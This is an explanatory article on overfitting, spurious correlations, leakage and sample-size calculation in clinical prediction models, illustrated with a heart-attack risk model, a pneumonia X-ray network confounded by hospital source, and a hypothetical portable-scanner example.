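# Spurious correlations and overfitting in clinical machine learning

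## What do overfitting, spurious correlation and transfer mean for a clinical model?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that turns a patient's data into a diagnosis or an estimated risk. The data may be a few entries from the medical record, such as age and blood pressure, or a whole X-ray image. Doctors can use the result to decide whom to test further and whom to treat. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, report more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone, yet very few models for any disease reach routine practice. The reasons they give include small samples, overfitting, and the lack of a fair test in the patients the model is meant for.

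Overfitting means fitting chance patterns in the training sample that do not recur in new patients, even patients from the same source. A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the outcome that holds in the collected data but does not reflect the disease and need not hold elsewhere. Either can make a model appear to perform better than it will at another hospital. A model transfers if, in a new population, it remains accurate enough to be useful and its predicted risks match the observed outcome rates.

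### Two models, one from records and one from images

Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, work through a model that estimates the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. Its training data, meaning the patients whose known outcomes set the model's numbers, were 2,188 people from the western United States in a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs. Of these, 135 died. The model is a logistic regression with eight predictors. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to a constant, and squeezes the sum z into the range from 0 to 1:

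risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Fitting the model means finding the weights b that make the observed deaths and survivals most probable. This model needs only ten weights and a constant.

The image example is a neural network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained it on images from the US National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. In a neural network, each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. This network had 6,963,081 weights. Nobody specifies which parts of the image matter; training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the training images.

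Developers keep test data out of training and use them only to measure performance. They have to split the data by patient, so that no patient is in both the training and test data. In *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, a model for eye photographs scored 0.976 on AUC, a measure with a maximum of 1, when photographs of the same patient could be in both sets, and 0.934 when they could not.

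### How to measure whether a model is any good

AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) calculate AUC and 31 other measures for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in their data, 434 had a malignant tumour, so the prevalence (the share of patients in a population who have the condition) was 49%. The AUC was 0.91, which means that if each woman with a malignant tumour were paired at random with a woman with a benign one, the woman with the malignant tumour would have the higher estimate in about 91 of 100 pairs.

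A surgeon who must choose an operation also needs a cut-off. With the cut-off at an estimated risk of 10%, ADNEX classed 578 women as high-risk, of whom 414 had cancer, and 316 as low-risk, of whom 20 had cancer. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. A flagged patient would want to know how likely she is to have cancer, which neither figure gives. This probability is the positive predictive value, here 414 of 578, or 72%, and it depends on prevalence as well as on the model.

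Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the estimates. If every ADNEX risk were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but every woman would fall below the 10% cut-off. The actual ADNEX risks were also too low overall in these patients, though by much less, with 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of the predicted risks.

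Miscalibration of this sort changes who gets treated. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) cite a comparison of two cardiovascular risk models in 2 million British patients. The AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score. But Framingham overestimated risk, and at the usual 20% threshold it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2. The article also describes the calibration slope, which should be 1. Overfitting typically produces a slope below 1, which means that risk estimates are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

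All these figures depend on which patients' data are used to calculate them. Internal validation tests the model on patients from the same source as the training data. The simplest method is to hold out a random subset of patients for testing. Cross-validation splits the patients into, say, ten groups, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every group has been tested on once. Bootstrapping draws many new samples from the original patients, with replacement, rebuilds the model on each, and measures how much better each rebuilt model performs on its own sample than on the original patients. The average difference, called the optimism, is subtracted from the model's apparent performance. External validation uses patients from a hospital, trial or population that played no part in training.

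Riley and colleagues tested the heart attack model on the remaining 38,642 patients of the same trial. The AUC was 0.81 and the predicted total number of deaths was almost exactly right, but the calibration slope was 0.72. This combination looks more like the result of overfitting to 135 deaths than of a sicker or healthier population, though the slope alone isn't enough to tell. This was also an easy test, since all the patients had entered a single trial. In a harder test, the pneumonia network's AUC fell from 0.931 on held-out patients from the two training institutions to 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the second figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885), but even the top of that range is well below 0.931.

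### Chance patterns, shortcuts and different patients

A drop like that can have more than one cause.

Overfitting is the oldest worry. In any sample some features go with the outcome by luck, and a model with many weights and few patients will make use of them. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with data on 20,207 trauma patients, giving a logistic regression four real predictors of death and ten columns of pure noise. Fitted to all the patients, it had an AUC of 0.815. Fitted to small samples and scored on those same samples, it had anything from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average far too much. (The luck of the sample also moves the individual patient's estimate from one rebuilt model to the next, which statisticians call instability.)

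A spurious correlation exists in the data, and it becomes a shortcut when a model uses it to make predictions. This distinction comes from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field. The correlation is often caused by a confounder, a third factor such as the hospital that influences both the feature and the outcome.

Other authors call the same thing the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces. He failed when he could not see them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups such cases under the name "shortcut learning" and adds a small example, a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at top right or bottom left, and the moons at top left or bottom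 right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. It did no better than chance on pictures that broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned only position.

The remaining failure can occur even when the model has learned real signs of the disease, because the new patients may be older, less ill, or much less likely to have the condition. Any difference between the training data and the data the model is used on is called distribution shift. Strictly, the term also covers the failed shortcut, since something changed between the hospitals in that case too, but a model that relied on signs of the disease would still have worked after that particular change.

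Internal validation can reveal overfitting but not shortcuts. Chance patterns in the training patients are absent from the held-out patients, so an overfitted model does worse on them. A shortcut comes from how a hospital works, so it is also present in held-out patients from the same hospital. Geirhos and colleagues define overfitting features as those that fail on new data of the same kind, and shortcut features as those that work on such data but fail on data that differ systematically. Zech and colleagues make the same point about their pneumonia network. They stopped training when results on a separate set of patients stopped improving, and every figure they report comes from held-out images, so overfitting in the ordinary sense does not explain the drop in performance in Indiana.

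### The portable scanner

Suppose Hospital A has X-rays of 1,000 patients, 200 with pneumonia and 800 without. It keeps a portable scanner for patients too frail to leave their beds. Frail patients also catch pneumonia more often, so frailty is a confounder. The hospital used the portable scanner for 160 of the patients with pneumonia and 80 of those without. Now suppose a model learns only to detect some trace of the portable scanner in the image, and predicts pneumonia whenever it finds one.

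The rule flags 160 of the 200 patients with pneumonia, a sensitivity of 80%, and leaves 720 of the 800 others unflagged, a specificity of 90%. Its AUC, which for a yes-or-no rule is the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 0.85. If scanner and disease were unrelated, we would expect about 48 pneumonia patients on the portable machine rather than 160, so chance does not explain the pattern.

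Suppose the developers hold out 300 patients at random. Apart from small random variation, the proportions in the held-out set match those in the original data. Hospital B has the same number of patients with and without pneumonia, but its radiology department is short of room, so it X-rays half of each group at the bedside.

| Patients | Pneumonia: portable / fixed | No pneumonia: portable / fixed | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
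|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, all 1,000 | 160 / 40 | 80 / 720 | 80% | 90% | 0.85 |
| Hospital A, 300 held out | 48 / 12 | 24 / 216 | 80% | 90% | 0.85 |
| Hospital B, 1,000 | 100 / 100 | 400 / 400 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

In hospital B the rule is no better than a coin toss. Cross-validation or bootstrapping in hospital A would not have revealed this, because both reuse patients from hospital A. Ten thousand more patients from hospital A would not have revealed it either, because they would only help estimate the 80% and the 90% more precisely.

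The predicted risks would also be wrong in hospital B. A logistic regression trained in hospital A with the scanner as its only input would predict a 67% risk for patients scanned with a portable scanner (160 of 240) and a 5% risk for all others (40 of 760). In hospital B, the true risk is 20% in both groups. The model would predict about 360 cases there, but the actual number is 200.

A rule with the same sensitivity and specificity that relies on a real sign of pneumonia in the lung might keep both figures wherever it is used. In hospital A, 67% of the patients it flags have pneumonia. In a clinic where only 20 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 16 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980, so just 14% of its alarms are right. A doctor who still reads an alarm as a 67% risk will treat far too many people. This is also a failure of transfer, but it is easy to fix by recalibrating the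 model so that an alarm in the clinic means a 14% risk. Recalibration can't fix the scanner rule, because it would change both of that rule's estimates to 20% in hospital B, which is accurate on average but useless for telling one patient from another.

So a good internal result is no evidence against a shortcut, and very often it is the only result available. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) to medical images. They could confirm independent external validation in 173 of them.

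However, an external test can miss a spurious correlation that also holds at the new hospital. The rule would score well again at a third hospital that used its portable scanner as hospital A does. Zech and colleagues raise this possibility for portable scanners and for the chest drains that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the drain could do well at many hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no drain yet.

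## How does a model overfit a small clinical dataset?

Suppose a hospital has records of 500 heart attack patients, 35 of whom died, and half of all patients carry a blood marker unrelated to death. We would expect 17 or 18 of the 35 to carry it, but in about 4% of such samples, the split among the dead is 24 to 11 or more uneven by chance. If 24 of the dead and half of the survivors carry the marker, a logistic regression gives the marker a weight that more than doubles a carrier's estimated odds of death. With 2,851 deaths, an equally unlikely split would raise the estimated odds by only about 8%.

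Adding a thousand survivors to the 500 patients would barely help, because nearly all the chance variation comes from having only 35 deaths. Statisticians have therefore traditionally judged a dataset by its number of events (patients who had the outcome) rather than its number of patients.

Most datasets also contain many features. If the hospital had measured 20 unrelated markers, the probability that at least one of them split the deaths that unevenly would be 57%. A developer who tries all 20 and keeps the strongest will often put noise into the model, and readers of the final formula won't see the other 19. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020) therefore counts the parameters for all candidate predictors, including any the developers later dropped. A tumour grade with three levels needs two parameters, and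 a curved relation between age and risk needs at least two. Brain scans push the count much higher. *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion*, a review from January 2026, describes studies of 19 to 274 people at risk of psychosis, often with more than 100 features per person.

Developers also make choices unrelated to features, such as how to fill in missing values, which algorithm to use and when to stop training. If they try several options on the same patients and keep whichever scores best, they are selecting partly for quality and partly for luck, and luck plays a larger part the more options they try.

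The resulting estimates are too extreme, and the calibration slope falls below 1.

### The heart attack study

Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, fitted a logistic regression to data from all 40,830 patients in the trial behind the previous section's heart attack model, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. The regression had eight predictors, including age, sex, blood pressure and previous heart attacks, and a lasso penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero. Its AUC was 0.80. They then fitted the same kind of model to 500 of the patients chosen at random, 35 of whom had died, and the AUC was 0.82. A developer who had only the small dataset might well have thought the model promising.

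To find out how much each patient's estimate depended on the luck of the sample, they used bootstrapping, this time to measure instability rather than to correct the AUC:

1. Build the model on the original n patients and record its estimate for each of them.
2. Draw n patients at random from the same group, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Build a new model on the drawn sample. Repeat every step of the original development, including any selection of predictors and the choice of penalty.
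4. Use the new model to estimate the risk of each of the original n patients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.
6. For each patient, compare all the new estimates with the original one, and average the absolute differences.

| | 40,830 patients, 2,851 deaths | 500 patients, 35 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the original model | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| New estimates for a patient originally given a 20% risk | 15% to 25% | about 0% to 80% |
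| Average difference, all patients | 0.28 percentage points | 2.3 percentage points |
| Average difference, worst patient | 2.7 percentage points | 14 percentage points |

The average difference is only 2.3 points because most heart attack patients have a low estimated risk in every version of the model. The estimates vary more for patients at higher risk, for whom they matter most. If doctors acted on any risk of 10% or more, some patients with an original estimate of 20% would have a 15 to 20% chance of falling below the cut-off in another version.

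AUC gives no warning of this. When the researchers applied the rebuilt models to the 500 patients, 95% of the AUCs lay between 0.77 and 0.82. With 35 deaths and 465 survivors there are 16,275 pairs to put in order, and any one survivor appears in only 35 of them. If that survivor's estimate rose from 0 to 80% and every one of the 35 pairs came out wrong as a result, the AUC would fall by about 0.002. When many estimates move at once, some pairs fall out of order while others fall into it, so much of the change cancels. (Models with equal accuracy can also differ in the features they rely on, which makes them harder to interpret.)

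Calibration is more sensitive to dataset size. The rebuilt models' calibration curves, which plot observed against predicted risk, nearly overlapped for the full dataset but differed widely for the small one.

A model's risk estimates also vary when each version is fitted to a fresh sample, so the instability seen in bootstrapping isn't just a result of resampling the same people. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2022) describes a simulation in which everyone's true risk was known. The outcome depended on one real predictor, and the data also included ten columns of noise. Riley and Collins drew 1,000 fresh samples of 100 people and fitted a lasso model to each. Estimates for one person with a true risk of about 50% ranged from 14% to 85%. Even with 5,000 people in each sample, the estimates for someone at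 50% still varied by about 10 percentage points either way. Riley and colleagues warn that bootstrapping a small and unrepresentative sample may even understate the instability.

Uncertainty in a patient's estimated risk doesn't always matter. If doctors treat everyone above 10%, a patient will be treated whether her risk is 30% or 90%. Giving statins to people above a threshold can also reduce heart disease in a population even if many individual estimates are unreliable. Riley and colleagues accept both points. But a range from 0 to 80% includes any cut-off a doctor might plausibly use, and a patient who hears "your risk is 20%" will reasonably think it describes her own case.

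### Why a penalty helps but does not cure

The lasso adds a charge for large weights to the usual fitting of a logistic regression. It minimises

−ln L + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … )

where L is the probability of the observed outcomes under the model, the b's are the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is ordinary logistic regression. As λ rises, the weights shrink, and those that improve the fit least reach exactly zero and drop out. Ridge regression, a close relative, penalises the squares of the weights and shrinks them without dropping any.

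The lasso does remove some noise. Riley and Collins took 752 patients from the heart attack trial, 53 of whom had died, and added 20 columns of random numbers to seven ordinary predictors. When they forced all 27 predictors into a standard logistic regression, the rebuilt models' estimates differed from the original ones by 3.8 percentage points on average. The lasso reduced this difference to 2.9 points. A lasso model with only the seven ordinary predictors, on a sample of the same size, averaged 1.9 points, so the penalty removed about half of the error added by the noise columns. Patients with an original estimate of 20% still received estimates from about 5% to 50%.

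Developers usually choose the penalty strength, λ, by cross-validation, trying many values and keeping the one that works best on left-out patients. In a small dataset, the choice depends partly on chance. Riley, Ensor and colleagues explain that when noise happens to look like signal, the model appears to fit very well and cross-validation typically selects too little shrinkage. It is therefore likely to choose a weak penalty for the samples that most need a strong one.

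Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025), in *A general sample size framework*, measured overfitting at different sample sizes for a model that predicts complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure. They treated a reference model based on earlier research as the truth, simulated outcomes for 100,000 women, and built 1,000 models from separate samples of each size. With samples of 75 women, about 51 of whom had complications, ordinary logistic regression had an average calibration slope of 0.45, where 1 is ideal, which indicates severe overfitting. The lasso averaged 0.93, but its 95% range ran from −0.03 to 3.23. At the bottom of that range, the predicted risks have almost no relation to the outcome, and at the top they are much too close to the average risk. A developer has only one dataset, so a good average across simulated datasets doesn't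 ensure that their own model will be well calibrated. With samples of 456 women, the lasso averaged 1.03, with a range of 0.73 to 1.45.

More flexible methods have this problem too. To reduce instability, a random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different bootstrap sample. Yet on 752 heart attack patients with seven predictors, Riley and Collins measured an average difference of 4.4 percentage points for a random forest, more than twice the lasso's 1.9. When they set some patients aside to recalibrate the forest, a common practice, the difference rose to 6.7 points, largely because fewer patients were left for training.

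### How many patients are enough?

For decades the usual rule was "one in ten", which requires at least ten events for every candidate predictor parameter. Thirty-five deaths would then allow three parameters. The rule rests mainly on simulations from the 1990s, which tested how accurately a regression estimates its weights, rather than how accurately it estimates individual patients' risks. Other statisticians have proposed fewer than ten events per parameter, or 15, 20 or 50. No single number can be right for every model, because the requirement also depends on how common the outcome is and how well the predictors work.

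Riley, Ensor and colleagues recommend a calculation in its place. For a yes-or-no outcome the developers work out how many patients they need to meet each of four criteria, and take the largest number. The sample must be large enough to estimate the overall risk precisely, to keep the average error of the individual estimates small, to keep overfitting small, and to keep the measured fit close to the true fit. The overfitting criterion often demands the most patients. Its formula is

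n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

Here n is the number of patients, p is the number of candidate predictor parameters, and ln is the natural logarithm. S is the shrinkage factor, the number by which developers would multiply all the weights to correct for overfitting. The usual target is S = 0.9, a correction of 10%. R² is the Cox-Snell R², which measures how much the predictors improve the fit. Developers must guess its value in advance from earlier models.

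The likelihood ratio statistic, LR, is twice the gain in ln L when the predictors enter the model. With p columns of pure noise, LR would be about p on average, so p/LR is roughly the share of the fit that noise alone would supply. This gives the shrinkage estimate S = 1 − p/LR, which *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* attributes to van Houwelingen and Le Cessie. The Cox-Snell R² is defined as 1 − e^(−LR/n). The formula comes from combining these two equations and dividing R² by S, because the fit in the training sample overstates the true fit.

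The formula reproduces the 1,698 patients that Riley, Ensor and colleagues report are required for 20 parameters, an R² of 0.1 and S = 0.9.

The heart attack model's predictors explained 21% of the variation, measured on a scale with a maximum of 1. The Cox-Snell R² has a lower maximum for a yes-or-no outcome, about 0.40 when 7% of patients die, so its value here is about 0.21 × 0.40 = 0.084. With eight parameters and S = 0.9, the required sample size n is about 820 patients. About 57 of them would die, or 7 per predictor. The sample of 500 had 35 deaths, or about 4 per predictor.

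Riley, Ensor and colleagues also work through a model for pre-eclampsia and one for the return of a blood clot in a vein:

| Model | Candidate parameters | R² | Patients needed | Events | Events per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death after a heart attack | 8 | 0.084 | about 820 | 57 | 7 |
| Pre-eclampsia | 30 | 0.05 | 5,249 | 263 | 8.75 |
| Return of a blood clot | 30 | 0.051 | 5,143 | 692 | 23.1 |

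The rule of ten is slightly too strict for the first two models and far too lax for the third. The clot predictors explain only about 8% of the variation, compared with an assumed 15% for pre-eclampsia, and weak predictors are harder to tell from noise.

The formula gives a minimum sample size that limits overfitting on average, but predictions for individual patients can still be unstable. In the 500-patient sample, one patient's risk ranged from 0 to 80%, even though the formula gives an expected shrinkage factor of about 0.85, which suggests mild overfitting. When Riley and Collins tested a lasso model on 752 patients, the minimum for seven predictors, patients with an original estimate of 40% still had a 95% range of about 20% to 60%. In the pre-eclampsia simulation, the formula's minimum was 456 women, and only 46% of samples that size gave a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1 after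 a uniform correction for overfitting. Machine learning methods may need more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression, according to earlier simulations that Riley, Ensor and colleagues cite. For such methods, the 2025 framework replaces the formula with a full simulation, in which developers build the planned model on many artificial samples and measure its performance.

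Developers also have to apply the formula correctly. *Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a coronary disease study from September 2026, counted all 32 candidate parameters before any selection, calculated that it needed 1,756 patients, and had 2,067. *Integration of digital physicalomics and dual-fluid metabolomics flux ratios*, a kidney disease study from April 2026, quotes the same formula with 15 candidates, an R² of 0.25 and S = 0.9, but gives the answer as about 255. The correct answer is 461, and the study had only 282 patients, which it describes as comfortably enough. It also claims to pass the rule of ten by dividing its 100 events by the 8 variables in the final model, but dividing by the 15 candidates gives 6.7.

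### Leakage and reused test sets

Overfitting should at least be visible when developers test the model on patients it has not seen, but two common mistakes can make this test unreliable.

One way a model can overfit is through leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define as a spurious relationship between features and outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They gathered 22 papers that had reported such errors in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. They regard 294 as a lower bound because most of the 22 papers had checked only the text of the studies, not the code.

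A clear clinical example is a model for predicting high blood pressure. Filho and colleagues found that its inputs included whether the patient was taking drugs for high blood pressure. Such a model will do very well on existing records, because doctors prescribe these drugs to people they have already diagnosed. But it is no use for a new patient who hasn't yet been diagnosed or prescribed the drugs.

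Leakage can also make chance patterns in the training set appear in the test set. Suppose researchers have 40 people, 20 of them ill, and 1,000 markers whose values are set by coin tosses. On average, about one marker will match the diagnosis in at least 30 of the 40 people. If the researchers select that marker before dividing the people into training and test sets, it will be right about 75% of the time in both sets but only half the time in new patients. To avoid this, they have to repeat the search for markers within each training set, without looking at the test patients. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a review from October 2026, reports that researchers in its field frequently selected features on the full dataset before splitting it. Splitting by photograph instead of by patient, as in the eye study in the previous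 section, is also leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a similar case in which researchers predicted gene mutations from tissue images and had the same patients in both sets.

The other mistake is to use the test set more than once. Each time developers look at the test score, change something and test again, they use the test patients to shape the model. Suppose they try 20 versions, all truly 70% accurate, on the same 50 test patients. If the versions erred independently, the best would score about 82% on average, purely by luck. With 1,000 test patients, it would score about 73%. Real versions tend to make the same mistakes, so luck would raise the best score by less.

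Raman spectroscopy, which identifies tissue from the way it scatters laser light, provides a clinical example. *Machine Learning of Raman Spectroscopy Data for Classifying Cancers*, a review of recent cancer studies, found researchers choosing their models' settings, and even the method for cleaning the spectra, without a separate set of patients for that purpose. They then reported the same score they had used to choose the settings. The review concludes that the high accuracies in this field are probably overestimated, but the studies were too varied for it to calculate by how much. Other fields have a similar gap in evidence. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a 2025 review of cancer biomarkers, counts tuning on the test set as leakage and notes that most demonstrations of leakage come from methodological research rather than prospective trials.

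The standard remedy is to divide the patients into three sets, one for training, one for choosing between versions of the model, and one held back for a final test. In a small dataset, this leaves little data in each set. A fifth of the 500 heart attack patients would include about seven deaths, too few to measure anything well. Riley, Ensor and colleagues advise against splitting and recommend training on everyone, then correcting the result by bootstrapping. This works only if the bootstrap repeats every choice the developers made, including informal ones they may no longer remember.

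### Do smaller studies claim higher accuracy?

In several fields, smaller studies report higher accuracy, even though a model trained on fewer patients should perform worse. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* compared sample size with accuracy across earlier brain-scan studies and found correlations of −0.41 for established schizophrenia and −0.59 for first episodes of psychosis, after the removal of one outlier. The vast majority of these studies up to 2015 reported accuracies between 70% and 100%, while results from 2016 onward ranged from chance level to 85%. *Brain disease research based on functional magnetic resonance imaging data* also describes accuracy falling as sample size increases, for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia.

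Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, identify small test sets as one cause, because accuracy measured on too few patients may be far from the real accuracy. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* measured this effect with a model trained to tell people with depression from healthy people by their brain scans. The model was 61% accurate with all 1,868 people. Small random samples from the same data, drawn to imitate small studies, gave accuracies of up to 95% with 20 people and up to 75% with 100. Even dummy classifiers that ignored the scans sometimes scored well, so the high scores came from the random error of a small test set, not from anything about the patients in the small samples.

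That error can raise or lower a score. A model with a true accuracy of 61% will score 75% or more on 20 test patients about one time in seven, but it will also often score below 50%. Random error alone would therefore scatter the small studies evenly around the truth. Their average is most likely too high because low scores are missing, either because researchers don't submit disappointing results or because journals don't print them. The psychosis study gives some support for this, since its plot of accuracy against study size was significantly lopsided, a common sign of missing studies. Leakage and repeated testing would add to the effect, since both inflate accuracy most when there are few patients.

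The strength of this pattern varies. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a review from September 2026, found a correlation of only −0.22 between sample size and accuracy across 209 studies. The correlation remained after adjustment for data type and testing method, but the full set of study characteristics explained just 13% of the variation in accuracy. The reviewers do not conclude that sample size causes the difference, because small studies may also involve easier tasks, such as telling patients with obvious disease from healthy volunteers.

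## Where do spurious features in clinical data come from?

A feature can become a shortcut if it correlates with the disease in the training data and leaves a trace in the record or image. Hospitals routinely create such features without intending to. They differ in how ill their patients are and which machines they buy, and their staff order tests and treat patients because they already suspect a disease. Patients also differ in ways that correlate with a disease but are not signs of it.

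### Prevalence that differs between hospitals

Zech and colleagues had 158,323 chest X-rays for their pneumonia study: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. The prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

The pneumonia rate was thirty times higher in Mount Sinai's data than in Indiana's because the two sources differed in which patients they imaged and how they defined a case, not because lung infections are that much more common in New York. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients, whereas all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The labels came from radiologists' written reports, and the program that read Mount Sinai's reports counted a patient as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, while the other two sources were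 stricter.

A network that can tell the hospitals apart can therefore estimate the risk of pneumonia without using anything in the lungs. The researchers tested whether a network could tell them apart by training a separate one to identify the hospital system each image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

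How far would the hospital alone take a model? Suppose it gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. As with the portable-scanner rule, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which can also be written as

AUC = (1 + sensitivity − false-positive rate) / 2

where the false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. The two hospitals had 15,868 images with pneumonia, 14,515 of them from Mount Sinai, so the sensitivity is 0.915. They had 138,648 images without pneumonia, 27,881 of them from Mount Sinai, so the false-positive rate is 0.201. The AUC is (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for the same rule on their test images, which came from a random fifth of the patients and had slightly different proportions.

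Many published models would be proud of 0.86. The reason it is so high becomes clear if we sort all possible pairs, each with one pneumonia image and one image without pneumonia, by where the two images came from:

| Pneumonia image / other image | Share of all pairs | In the right order, sorting by hospital only | In the right order, sorting by hospital and then by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
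| Mount Sinai / NIH | 73.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Both Mount Sinai | 18.4% | 50% | 80.5% |
| Both NIH | 6.8% | 50% | 73.3% |
| NIH / Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs | 100% | 85.7% | 92.9% |

The last column uses the results of the real network, trained on both hospitals. Its AUC was 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. A model can score higher on the mixture than on either part by telling the hospitals apart. One that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ordered the images within each hospital only as well as this network did, would score 0.929 on the mixed set. The network may not have done exactly this, but it could have reached about 0.93 without being any better at identifying disease from the lungs than it was within each hospital.

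Pooling the data hardly helped with the lungs either. A network trained only on Mount Sinai data scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and one trained only on NIH data scored 0.750 at the NIH.

The network can't use the hospital as a clue in Indiana, because every image there comes from the same place. The pooled network's AUC of 0.815 on those images is close to its 0.805 within Mount Sinai. So the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 may mostly reflect the loss of the easy pairs, in which the two patients come from different hospitals, rather than a decline in the network's ability to recognise pneumonia. Those pairs don't help a doctor at Mount Sinai either, because she compares her patients with each other and not with patients in Maryland.

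Some of the advantage on mixed pairs may be legitimate. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that NIH patients rarely have pneumonia, yet it scored 0.862 on the mixed set, perhaps because Mount Sinai's patients also looked sicker. To separate the effect of prevalence from that of other factors, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall prevalence of 5%, with equal rates for men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals. The second column below is calculated from the formula above.

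| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from sorting by hospital only | Network's AUC, same two hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test data. As the hospital became more predictive of the disease, the internal score rose but the Indiana score did not. In the table, the networks trained on unbalanced data also appear to do worse in Indiana. This is plausible, since a network that can do well in training by identifying the hospital can rely less on the lungs, but the confidence intervals around the Indiana scores are wide and overlap heavily. The evidence for a gap between internal and external scores is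 stronger, since the difference was statistically significant in all four unbalanced cohorts.

Collecting data from several hospitals is a standard recommendation, but here it created the shortcut. A network trained on either hospital's data alone could not have learned that Mount Sinai patients are more likely to have pneumonia.

### Equipment and marks on the image

Image features unrelated to disease can reveal which hospital took an X-ray. The most obvious candidate is the small metal token that a technician places at the edge of the X-ray to mark left or right, since its style varies between hospitals. These tokens strongly influenced Zech and colleagues' network for identifying hospitals, but the network could also identify hospitals without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least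 95% certainty. They suspect that the network used small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images, which radiologists wouldn't notice or care about.

Spurious features can also arise in data from a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network classified portable X-rays as coming from an inpatient ward or the emergency department without error on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand. A model that relied on this difference would fail as soon as the emergency department replaced its scanners, even if the patients stayed the same.

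The problem is worst when all the patients with the disease come from one source and all those without it come from another. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, many developers assembled their data this way. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reconstructed a typical dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its positive cases were 408 X-rays of 262 patients, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and its negative cases came from the same 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues used. DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding, because any consistent difference between the two collections, however trivial, would predict covid-19 perfectly.

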